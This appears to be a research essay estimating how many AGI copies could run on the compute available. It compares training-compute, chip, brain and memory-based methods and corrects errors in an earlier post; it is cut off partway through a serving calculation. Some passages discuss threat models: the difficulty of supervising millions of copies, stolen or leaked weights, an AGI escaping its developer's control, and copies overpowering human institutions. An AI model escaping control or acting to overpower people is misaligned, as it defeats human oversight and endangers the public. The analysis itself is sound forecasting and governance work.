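# Counting AGIs: how many advanced AI systems could run, and what the number means for control and proliferation

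## What is being counted, and why the number matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly any cognitive task a human professional can do. Some definitions are stricter than others, and the systems of late 2026 still fall short of a demanding one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, lists in its *Publications* a November 2026 test of six leading models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None of the six met its standard for an employee.

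Suppose, though, that a developer finished such a system tomorrow. How many of them could work at once? A finished AI system is a file, and copying a file costs almost nothing, so the answer depends on how many machines are available and how much of a machine each running system takes up. Stewart Hunter and Taylor (2024), in *Counting AGIs*, a project for a course on AI governance, put the stakes this way: if each AGI needs so much computing power that only a few can run, the world just after the invention looks much like the world just before it. A hundred million of them, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be more like a doubling of the US workforce. (Strictly, they would add about three quarters to the 135 million full-time workers of 2024.)

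### The basic formula

Nearly all published estimates assume that AGI will resemble today's language models. Such a model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers and occupies a large block of chips for months. Running the finished model is called inference. The model takes in and produces text in tokens, which are pieces of about three quarters of an English word. A copy, or instance, is one running process with its own stream of tasks, and many copies can share a single set of weights on the same chips. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run copies, even if they didn't pay for the training.

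Engineers measure computation in FLOP (one arithmetic operation) and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. With those units the estimate is one division:

number of copies = computing power available ÷ computing power one copy needs

The computing power available is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice (the utilisation). One copy needs computing power equal to the FLOP per token times the number of tokens it produces each second. A common rule of thumb puts the FLOP per token at twice the number of active parameters, which are those used to produce a given token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

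Stocks of chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives that chip's speed as 1,979 teraFLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

- A developer with one million H100-equivalents has a peak of 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second. At 10% utilisation, 2 × 10^20 of that is usable.
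- A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A copy that produces 100 tokens a second therefore needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second.
- Dividing one by the other gives 10 million copies, or ten per chip.

The inputs to this division are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a calculation from autumn 2025, uses an assumed utilisation of 5% to 30% and a guess of 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5. The 10 million copies in the example fall to 1.7 million at the pessimistic end of both ranges and rise to 60 million at the optimistic end.

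Speed matters as much, and it is partly a choice. By this calculation, the developer's chips produce a billion tokens a second, which could be 10 million copies at 100 tokens a second or 100 million copies at 10, so a number of copies means little without a stated speed. Memory also limits the number of copies. The chip's fast memory (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM) has to hold the model's weights and the working context of every copy, which is the text that the copy is currently processing, so longer contexts leave room for fewer copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second for one particular type of model, depending on the length of the context.

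### Models, agents and workers

Three quite different things go by the name of "the number of AIs".

The smallest count is the number of distinct models. Extrapolating from its records of announced models, Epoch AI expects around 30 above a high threshold of training compute by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Counts of products are similar. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents the technical and safety features of deployed agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. An earlier edition grouped different releases of a system, and versions built on different underlying models, under one entry (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, *Further Details*). That rule is sensible for a catalogue of products, but one entry may represent a dozen running copies or ten million.

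The formula gives the number of concurrent agents, meaning copies at work at the same moment. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives a workable definition of an agent: one continuously running session of a model like those behind the programming tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

A count of human-equivalent workers measures output instead. One such worker is the amount of AI work that equals what a person does in a working day, counting only tasks the AI can do. That condition still excludes many tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

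The same machines can give very different counts, depending on what is counted. Suppose a developer uses one model to run 1,000 agents at once, each working ten times as fast as a person. In an hour, those agents do the work of 10,000 people. Because they run 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works 40, they do the work of 42,000 full-time employees. If half of their output is wrong and has to be discarded, that figure falls to 21,000.

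Published estimates differ in the same way. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could support 33–171 million concurrent agents running frontier models. Li and Bye estimate that those agents would work as many hours as about 140–700 million full-time employees. The second range is about four times the first only because the agents work a longer week; it does not account for their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, gives copies and speed separately. It projects about a million copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6% of one company's computing power.

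Saying that a model is "ten times faster than a person" also requires a difficult conversion, since people do not produce tokens. Epoch AI tried two conversion rates in its calculation for OpenAI. The first assumes that people think at around 380 words a minute, which makes about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on how many tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks that the research group METR has timed with human programmers, which makes a human working day equivalent to 800,000 to 8 million tokens. A copy that produces 100 tokens a second around the clock produces 8.6 million tokens a day, equivalent to 36 workers at the first rate and between one and eleven at the second. If a model uses more tokens on each task to get better answers (inference scaling), the same number of copies can be equivalent to fewer workers.

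Even the number of concurrent agents is not precisely defined. A serving system typically processes requests from many users together, on a group of chips that jointly hold one set of weights, so no particular machine corresponds to a particular copy. An agent can also split its task among ten more sessions and merge the results afterwards, and whether that counts as one agent or eleven is a matter of convention. Stewart Hunter and Taylor consider the extreme case of a single central system that runs across many computers as needed and does the work of a whole company. Calling it one AGI would be correct but not useful, so they count in equivalents of human professionals. There is also no official count. According to MIT Media Lab's *The invisible economy*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment and has no framework for measuring AI agents.

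### Whose chips

The formula does not specify whose computing power to count in the numerator, and this choice can change the result more than utilisation does. One developer may run AGI only on the chips it already controls, or several rival developers may each run an AGI on their own chips. The weights may also get out through theft, deliberate release or the system's own escape, and the count would then include every suitable chip in the world.

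The table applies the rate from the worked example, ten copies per H100-equivalent, to each case. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2025, with about 44% running models and the rest used for training and experiments. It also estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports the world total as of January 2026.

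| Chips counted | H100-equivalents | Copies at ten per chip |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chips for running models | 480,000 | 4.8 million |
| OpenAI, all chips | 1.1 million | 11 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | 3–4.5 million | 30–45 million |
| All AI chips in the world | over 15 million | over 150 million |

The ratios matter more than the individual figures, because the dates do not match exactly and the rate is only illustrative. The world's stock of chips is about thirty times as large as the stock on which OpenAI runs its models. The bottom row is an upper limit, because a thief or an escaped system would not get hold of every chip.

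"Its own chips" is loose wording, since cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. This affects how long a new AGI would stay on the developer's existing capacity. Stewart Hunter and Taylor start from the chips that trained the system, arguing that rival firms would be competing for any other capacity and that a government running the project would keep it on secure machines. The security argument seems reasonable, but the competition argument is weaker. A company that can turn rented chips directly into professional labour can outbid almost every other customer of a cloud provider, and if two such companies bid against each other, the chips end up running AGI either way. Long-term contracts would slow this down, but nobody knows by how much. Stewart Hunter and Taylor use a multiplier of two or three to account for rivals, which is fair for a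 handful of similar projects but far too small for a leak.

All of these stocks are growing. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The capacity to run agents has recently grown faster. By Epoch AI's measure, it grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year when raw computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. An estimate of the AGI population therefore has to specify a date, as well as a speed and an owner.

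### What people have claimed to depend on the number

The most common claim is that large numbers of AI systems would speed up AI research. Frontier AI companies together employ on the order of 10,000 people, by Epoch AI's count, so even a few million human-equivalent researchers would far outnumber them. Stewart Hunter and Taylor treat the size of the human research workforce as the threshold for a system that could rapidly improve its own successors. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, disputes that greater numbers would bring such progress, because in the experiments he reviews, more agents in parallel finish many problems sooner but add little ability on harder ones. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI similarly argues that the difficulty of dividing and recombining work could hold back millions of virtual researchers. A second claim is that so many copies would be hard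 to supervise. If there were ten million, each of those 10,000 employees would have to watch a thousand, even if they all did nothing else. The number also affects how much damage stolen weights could do, since a thief can run only as many copies as their chips allow. It affects the balance between developers too, because if their models are equally good, the one with twice the chips has twice the workforce. The most extreme claim is that enough copies acting together could overpower human institutions.

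### The coldsnap

There is an obvious reason to doubt that the initial number matters at all. If AGI quickly designs something far more capable, the size of its first generation becomes a historical detail. Stewart Hunter and Taylor answer with a scenario they call an "AI coldsnap", in which capability reaches roughly the human level and then stays there for a substantial period. They give five possible causes:

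- Plateau: progress stops near the human level, either because the current type of model can go no further or because of some deeper limit on machine intelligence.
- Pause: governments halt frontier development, perhaps by international agreement.
- Collapse: a war over Taiwan, or some similar shock, breaks the supply of advanced chips for years.
- Abstention: developers hold back from building more capable systems, in keeping with their own published safety commitments.
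- Windup: the next training run costs hundreds of billions of dollars and takes months, and the experiments that precede it take time as well.

They claim only that these causes may together be likely enough to plan for, not that any one of them is likely. The stronger part of their argument is that some of the causes become more probable just as AGI arrives. A system that can visibly do any professional's job might move governments to act, while a merely impressive one would not. In a coldsnap, the number of copies largely determines how much effect AGI has, and after a collapse of the chip supply that number could not grow beyond what existing hardware can run.

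The scenario is a good reason to care about the number, but a much weaker reason to count only the developer's own chips. A plateau, a chip shortage or a slow windup delays the next model, but during the delay the present model's weights can still leak, its developer can rent more capacity, and competitors can catch up. A long coldsnap would therefore tend to spread AGI over most of the world's chips. A pause might prevent some of this if it froze rivals just short of AGI, and a barely general system is less likely to escape than a far more capable one.

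Evidence from late 2026 counts against a near-term plateau. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but the investigation covered only one company and the public version omits some key findings. The findings also have no bearing on the chance of a war or a government pause. If capabilities keep improving, a count made when AGI arrives will be out of date within months, and will mainly be useful for showing how much research labour the developer starts with.

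## Estimates that start from the compute used in training

A forecaster can estimate that starting workforce from the training run, without knowing which chips the developer will own. When training ends, the developer can switch the chips used for training to running copies of the finished model. Dividing the run's size in FLOP by its length in seconds gives the speed at which those chips work, which can serve as the numerator of the basic formula.

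This reuse argument tends to produce large estimates. A language model learns from trillions of tokens, far more than one copy could read in a reasonable time, so developers run many copies of the unfinished model in parallel on different parts of the data. In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Finnveden (2023) concludes that anyone who can train a very capable model this way is bound to have the hardware to run a huge number of copies afterwards.

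### The early estimates

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that AI could overpower humanity through numbers alone, without being more intelligent than people. He estimated that whoever created the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He compared this to over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

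In a footnote, Karnofsky assumes 10^30 FLOP to train the system and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy. The computation used in training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. He adapted both figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computation that transformative AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using that central estimate with the same training computation would reduce the total to about 30 million years, although Karnofsky expects the report's central assumptions as a whole to give more copies than his own.

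The training compute equals 300 million copy-years, but the number of copies that the training chips can run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, they can run about 300 million copies. If it took 100 days, the same compute required 3.65 times as many chips, which can run over a billion copies.

These estimates also assume that the developer can afford as much compute to run the system as it used to train it. A developer that owns its chips can keep using them, but one that rents them might have spent its whole budget on training. This seems a minor problem for AGI in particular, since investors who paid for a speculative training run would presumably pay as much again once it had worked.

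Davidson (2023), in *Continuous doesn’t mean slow*, did the same calculation for an existing model, OpenAI's GPT-4. He assumed a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP over four months, or about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so he inferred it from the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 finding that about 20 training tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. That gave 10^12 FLOP per token. The chips could then produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

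Davidson extended this to later models by assuming that each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the last, which gives 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. In an example from his longer report on the speed of AI takeoff, AGI takes 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP per second to run, so the amount of compute used in training would be enough to run about 3 trillion copies for a year.

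Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that developers would be able to run many millions of AGIs, perhaps equivalent to 100 million people, and soon afterwards run them at ten times human speed or more. He started from the number of chips he expected companies to have for running models. His estimate depends on the cost per token staying about flat as models improve. As evidence, he cited GPT-4, which cost less per token in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release. Under the Chinchilla laws, 100 times more training compute means a model only ten times larger, and he thought better algorithms would roughly cancel that tenfold increase.

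Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the reuse argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wrote that the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. Taken at face value, these figures imply at least tens of millions of human-equivalent workers. Amodei gave little of the calculation behind them. His speed estimate is based on how fast models read and write a page, which is a poor guide to how fast they finish a job.

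### The identity behind the numbers

Short algebra reproduces most of these estimates. Let P be the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens, T the length of the training run in seconds, and s the number of tokens one copy produces per second.

- Running the model costs about 2P FLOP per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition.
- Training costs about 6P FLOP per token. The forward pass costs 2P, as above, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much.
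- The whole run therefore takes 6PD FLOP, and the chips work at 6PD ÷ T FLOP per second.
- If the developer switches the same chips to running the model, and uses them equally well, they produce (6PD ÷ T) ÷ 2P = 3D ÷ T tokens per second.

Dividing by the speed of one copy gives:

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (run length in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

Finnveden published the same result in the form 3mp/N tokens per second, where mp is the number of training tokens and N is the length of the training run.

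The estimated number of copies doesn't depend on the number of parameters. A model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to train on the same data and ten times as much to run, so the larger block of chips that trained it can run the same number of copies.

LifeArchitect's page *GPT-4* reproduces a leak, never confirmed by OpenAI, that says GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens and uses about 280 billion parameters for each token. Suppose the training run lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips that trained GPT-4 could then process three times 13 trillion tokens in 8.64 million seconds when running it, or about 4.5 million tokens a second. At ten tokens a second per copy, OpenAI could have run about 450,000 copies on those chips. The leaked figures also imply that training took 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25, although the agreement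 means little if both come from the same leak.

Davidson estimated that GPT-4 had about 500 billion parameters, nearly twice the leaked number. This error barely affects his answer, because model size cancels out of the calculation. His result is close to 450,000 because he used the Chinchilla scaling laws to estimate about 10 trillion training tokens, which is not far from 13 trillion.

The identity also explains why Karnofsky's figure is so much larger. At ten tokens a second, his 10^16 seconds of running correspond to 33 quadrillion training tokens, about 2,600 times as many as in the leak. Finnveden describes one way such numbers could arise. If a model has to learn from whole tasks that each take an hour, every training example contains thousands of tokens' worth of work. Training then takes thousands of times more compute relative to running, so the chips that trained the model can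 run thousands of times more copies.

The length of the training run is easy to overlook. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) multiplies 24,000 H100 chips, the size of a cluster Meta used to train its Llama 3 models, by the 2,000 tokens a second that each chip can generate with the 70-billion-parameter version. At 40 tokens a second per copy, that makes 1.2 million copies, and the post applies this ratio to AGI. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the identity gives the same answer only if training took the whole cluster about 11 days. That is plausible for a model of this size, but few people expect anyone to train AGI that quickly. With the same data and a 100-day run, the count falls to 130,000.

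Model size cancels out of the estimate only if the amount of training data stays the same. If training compute is fixed, halving the parameters lets the developer double the data, and the number of copies doubles. Developers have moved in this direction. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the Chinchilla ratio. If a developer keeps the ratio of data to parameters constant, both grow with the square root of training compute, so a training run 100 times larger uses enough chips to run ten times as many copies of the resulting model.

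The identity needs a small correction for reinforcement learning, a newer training method in which a model generates attempts at a task and learns from their success or failure. Each token that the model both generates and learns from takes about 8P FLOP, so it should count four times instead of three. A generated token that the developer discards counts once. The identity still holds with these weights, but outsiders rarely know how many tokens of each kind a run contained.

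### The human yardsticks

Davidson deliberately makes a generous allowance of ten tokens a second for everything one person writes, says and thinks. Other measures are much lower. In *Counting AGIs*, Stewart Hunter and Taylor collected four rates and added a fifth measure based on the brain's computing power rather than on words. The table applies each measure to the chips that trained GPT-4.

| Yardstick for one person | Tokens a second | Copies on GPT-4's training chips |
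|---|---|---|
| Davidson's allowance, read as ten words a second | 13.3 | 340,000 |
| Reading, 238 words a minute | 5.3 | 850,000 |
| Aschenbrenner's rate for inner speech, 100 tokens a minute | 1.7 | 2.7 million |
| Typing, 52 words a minute | 1.2 | 3.9 million |
| Human brain, 10^15 FLOP per second | not applicable | 2,400 |

The choice among the word-based rates changes the answer by a factor of 11. (The top row is slightly off. Davidson said "words" in an interview, but his written calculation uses ten tokens.)

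Typing speed is the weakest of these because it counts only the text produced, not the thinking behind it. Reading speed measures intake, and a language model can take in a long text in parallel, much faster than it can write one. Inner speech is the nearest human counterpart to the reasoning text that current models produce before they answer, but nobody knows how much human thought is in words. Epoch AI's rate of 380 words a minute over an eight-hour day is about eight tokens a second.

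Unlike these rates, Epoch AI's estimate is based on completed work. It uses timed software tasks to arrive at 28 to 280 tokens per second of a person's working day. At that rate, GPT-4's training chips would support only 16,000 to 160,000 workers. The number of tokens a job takes is therefore at least as uncertain as the rate of human speech.

The brain yardstick comes from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Carlsmith's range is based on 10^13 to 10^15 signals crossing synapses each second, at 1 to 100 FLOP each. Byrnes puts the rate at no more than 10^14 signals per second and thinks one FLOP is enough for each,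 because the relevant operations look to him like simple logic. He would lower the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100 for software that implements the brain's learning method directly instead of imitating neurons, but he offers no justification for this.

Byrnes also cites a higher figure from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast is that running a human-level system will take 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second five years after the first one is demonstrated. A developer with 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP per second could run 220 million copies at Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 per copy, 22 million at Carlsmith's 10^15, and 73,000 at the Metaculus median.

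The brain figure is a much weaker guide than the word rates if AGI resembles current language models. GPT-4 at ten tokens a second uses under 6 × 10^12 FLOP per second, less than 1% of Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 for the brain. GPT-4 was plainly not AGI, but later models have surpassed it without coming close to 10^15 FLOP per second at that speed. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5's active parameters lies almost entirely below the leaked figure for GPT-4.

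### Four methods applied to 2030

Stewart Hunter and Taylor used these yardsticks in four calculations. For the first three, they ran Epoch AI's published projection code, which gives a largest feasible training run of about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, limited by electricity. Spread over 100 days, that is 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP per second.

The fixed-ratio method divides GPT-3's training compute by the compute it uses per token, and assumes that AGI will have the same ratio. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train and uses 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, so the ratio is about 900 billion.

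The flat-cost estimate starts from ChatGPT's traffic in 2024, which Stewart Hunter and Taylor put at roughly 9 million tokens a second. It assumes that the cost of a token stays constant and that the number of tokens grows as fast as training compute, about 9,000-fold between GPT-4 and 2030.

**Brain.** Divide the available FLOP per second by 10^15.

This estimate assumes that a leading company has computing power equal to 102 million H100 chips in 2030. Benjamin Todd estimated that one H100 running GPT-4 can produce about 256 tokens a second. If training compute grows 10,000-fold from GPT-4 and the growth is split evenly between model size and training data, the 2030 model has 100 times as many parameters, so each H100 produces about 2.56 tokens a second.

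The last column of the table gives the number of training tokens each method implies, calculated from the identity with a run of 100 days. This column is not in *Counting AGIs*.

| Method | Copies in 2030 at 13.3 tokens a second | Implied training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | 7,800 | 300 billion |
| Flat cost | 6.1 billion | about 230 quadrillion |
| Brain | 22 million (no word rate needed) | about 840 trillion |
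| Chips | 20 million | about 750 trillion |

At typing speed, the fixed-ratio result rises to 90,000 and the chip result to 225 million. Stewart Hunter and Taylor also give a range of 65 million to 750 million for the chip method if faster memory more than triples each chip's output.

The results differ by a factor of nearly 800,000, and so do the implied amounts of training data. The fixed ratio is three times the number of training tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the method implies an AGI trained on only that many, and nobody would build such a model because it would need about 10^17 parameters to use up its training compute. Stewart Hunter and Taylor called it curious that their answer was the same for any size of training run, but this happens because model size cancels out. They describe this method as their least appealing, and it can safely be dropped.

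The flat-cost method errs in the opposite direction. If the model that runs in 2030 is no larger than GPT-4 but takes 9,000 times as much computation to train, it has to process about 9,000 times as much data, or about 120 quadrillion tokens. (The table's figure is twice that because the method starts from ChatGPT's traffic, which was about twice what GPT-4's training chips could produce.) A developer could avoid this by training a very large model, using it to teach a small one (a technique called distillation), and running only the small one. Aschenbrenner is also right that prices per token have stayed low while models improved, so the premise isn't absurd. But six billion copies should count as an extreme case, because it requires the whole 9,000-fold increase to go into running more copies and none into running a larger model.

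The other two methods, based on chips and on the brain, both give about 20 million copies. The identity gives a similar number. If parameters and data grow equally until 2030, the training data reach about 1.2 quadrillion tokens, and the training chips can run 32 million copies at 13.3 tokens a second each. The chip and identity figures agree because both methods split the growth evenly between model size and data. The brain figure agrees only by chance, since a brain estimate ten times higher or lower would be equally reasonable.

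The chip method is also inconsistent with the other three methods, because it assumes a larger training run. Its 102 million H100-equivalents match a projection in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which finds that chip production would be sufficient for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP on 100 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly five times the run that the electricity supply would allow, which the other three methods use. Epoch AI also gives a range of 20 million to 400 million for its chip projection, and that range alone would put the result anywhere between 4 million and 77 million copies.

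### Errors in the 2024 post

*Counting AGIs* contains several slips that matter to anyone reusing its numbers.

- The printed ratio of GPT-4's training compute to its FLOP per token is 59.7 billion, or 597 billion if only a tenth of the parameters are active. The correct values are 100 times larger, 5.97 trillion and 59.7 trillion. The populations printed beside them (52,000 and 518,000 at 13.3 tokens a second) are right, because Stewart Hunter and Taylor calculated those from FLOP per second directly.
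- The post gives training compute as 2 × parameters × tokens. The factor should be 6. With 2, Davidson's training budget would imply a GPT-4 of about 870 billion parameters, and not the 500 billion that the post correctly reports from him.
- It shows Davidson dividing 2 × 10^25 FLOP by 115 days to get 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. That division gives 2 × 10^18. Davidson's own figure was 3 × 10^25, which gives the printed result.
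- In the flat-cost and brain tables, the rows labelled 2034 and 2035 contain the projections for 2033 and 2034.

None of this changes the results for 2030, but the headline average is hard to interpret. Stewart Hunter and Taylor average every estimate for every year and get 2.8 billion AGIs, or 61 million once they remove the ten highest and the ten lowest. They then multiply by 24 to allow for machines that never sleep (3), several AGI projects (4, although elsewhere they suggest 2 or 3) and an end to further training (2). This gives final figures of 67 billion and 1.5 billion. These averages mix estimates for dates up to a decade apart, during which the available computation grows several-thousand-fold, and they give more weight to methods whose tables have more rows. It is much better to choose a year and look at the numbers for that year, as the post itself advises.

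### How much of a developer's hardware a training run reveals

In the reuse argument, the training cluster stands for all of the developer's compute. This was a fair approximation when a final training run used most of a company's best chips, but it is now a poor one.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor used a projection in which the largest training run of 2025 takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second over 100 days. Training generally uses 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at half the speed of 8-bit. At 40% utilisation, such a run needs about 70,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI devoted roughly 620,000 of its 1.1 million H100-equivalents to training and experiments that autumn. The projected run would have taken 6% of all the company's chips and about 11% of those used for training and experiments. OpenAI does not publish the size of its runs, so the true share could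 be quite different, but even a run three times as large would have left two thirds of the training and experiment chips for other work.

Individual data centres have outgrown older training runs by an even wider margin. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. By the reuse argument, the site could run about 30 million copies of GPT-4, each at ten tokens a second. Lee expected another site, Colossus 2, to more than double Atlanta's rate by the end of 2026. Final training runs have also grown since GPT-4, so the present gap is smaller than 70 to 1, but developers clearly use much of this capacity for experiments and smaller runs.

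Stewart Hunter and Taylor considered this possibility, noting that the count should be ten times higher if a company spent only 10% of its computing power on training. They settled on a factor of two because research by Epoch AI suggested that companies should divide their computing power about equally between training models and running them. That research may well be right, but the training half includes the experiments and failed attempts that precede a final run, so the final run uses only part of it. On the 2025 figures, the correction for a company that moved all its chips to running AGI would be about 16 instead of 2. The reuse argument therefore gives something closer to a minimum for the number of AGIs the developer itself could run.

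Another correction lowers the estimate, which assumes that chips work as efficiently when running a model as when training it. In training, a chip processes long stretches of text at once and keeps its arithmetic units busy. When it produces text one token at a time, it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure* calculates that eight H100s serving a trillion-parameter model at 20 tokens a second would use under 5% of their arithmetic capacity if every parameter takes part in every token. Utilisation is higher when a model uses only a fraction of its parameters per token or when the chips handle many users together. If utilisation is 40% in training and 10% in running the model, the estimate of 450,000 copies of GPT-4 falls to about 110,000.

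### Byrnes's objection

In a comment on the 2024 post, Byrnes questioned the whole choice of numerator. For most purposes, he argued, the relevant population is the number of copies that would run if AGI occupied most of the world's chips. The developer's own chips set the limit only while four conditions all hold:

- No AGI has escaped the developer's control.
- Nobody has leaked or stolen the weights.
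- No other company has built an equivalent system.
- The developer has not yet raised the money, or signed the contracts, to rent much more capacity.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor replied that a coldsnap might make this period long. Byrnes thought the causes of a coldsnap were almost irrelevant, because they hold back new models and new chips but do not stop an existing model from spreading across existing chips. Stewart Hunter and Taylor conceded part of this but kept their modest multiplier for rivals. They also agreed that the calculation was worth doing for larger pools of chips, such as those of the United States and its allies.

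Byrnes also argues that the size of the population during this first period matters only if something happens then that affects what comes later, and he doubted that anything would. He expected the company to run benchmarks, do some science, make money and hold serious meetings, and he did not think even millions of obedient AGIs could make the world safe against uncontrolled ones built elsewhere. He is probably right that they couldn't. But the company could also use its copies for AI research, and a few months of that might give it a lead that outlasts the period of containment. The developer's own chips are the right ones to count when estimating how much research the copies could do, though Byrnes's numerator is better for estimating the risks from leaks and escape.

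Finnveden had already made a version of the calculation for the whole world that does not require knowing how large AGI's training run will be. If the run is large, the chips used for it can run many copies, and if it is small, most of the world's chips are left over. He took a quarter of the world's stock in 2023, about 10^21 FLOP per second, and supposed that it was used for a year to train the largest model possible under the Chinchilla laws. The same chips could then produce about 23 million tokens a second, or roughly 500,000 streams at 50 tokens a second. This is a rough minimum for any model the world had enough compute to train in this way. It rises with the square root of the stock, so the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 would approximately double it.

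Finnveden inferred that AI would overtake human researchers in total output while each of its tokens was still worth much less than a second of a researcher's thought. In a later review of the post, a commenter objected that longer reasoning had turned out to improve the quality of a model's answers as well as their quantity, so the result might not look like a mass of mediocre thinking. Finnveden replied that many mediocre steps can add up to something as useful as better thinking, and that the whole process may look to a user like one very capable system.

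All of these estimates depend on AGI learning as language models do, from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Byrnes expects a different kind of system, closer to the brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he notes that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower when estimated from brains than from language models. This greatly weakens the reuse argument. A person takes about 20 years to become a capable adult. If a developer compressed that learning into 100 days, its training chips could afterwards run only 73 copies at human speed. Nearly all copies would then have to run on chips that weren't used in training. At Byrnes's figure of 10^14 FLOP per second for each copy, the AI chips in the world at the start of 2026, running at peak speed, could support about 300 million copies.

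## Estimates from chips, memory and serving tests

That figure of 300 million comes from dividing FLOP by FLOP at peak speed, which chips rarely approach when they produce text.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how large the error can be. It has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, so each token takes about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of its GB200 and GB300 chips, with a combined peak of 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP per second in 4-bit arithmetic. Dividing that peak by the FLOP per token gives 660 billion tokens a second, or 66 billion at 10% utilisation. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Epoch AI modelled how these chips would serve Kimi K2.6 and estimated a much lower 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second.

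### How one machine serves many copies

Epoch AI's calculation starts from a single GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that work as one machine. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, can read 576 terabytes a second from it, and has a peak speed of 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Kimi K2.6's weights take up half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes in total.

A request has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores a set of numbers for each one, which it uses when processing later tokens. These stored numbers, called the KV cache (for "keys and values"), are the working context of one copy. An input of 8,000 tokens fills about 280 megabytes and takes the rack about a millisecond of arithmetic.

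In the second stage, called decoding, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the rack has to read the weights again, along with the copy's whole KV cache. If only one copy is running, reading the active weights alone (16 gigabytes) takes 28 microseconds. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a microsecond, so the rack's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

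The remedy is batching, in which the rack runs many copies in step and generates a token for every copy each time it reads the weights. Different copies use different parts of the model, so a large batch requires reading all 500 gigabytes of weights, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. The copies can't share KV caches, so each copy adds about half a microsecond of reading time per token.

Suppose that B copies each read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000. The rack then needs:

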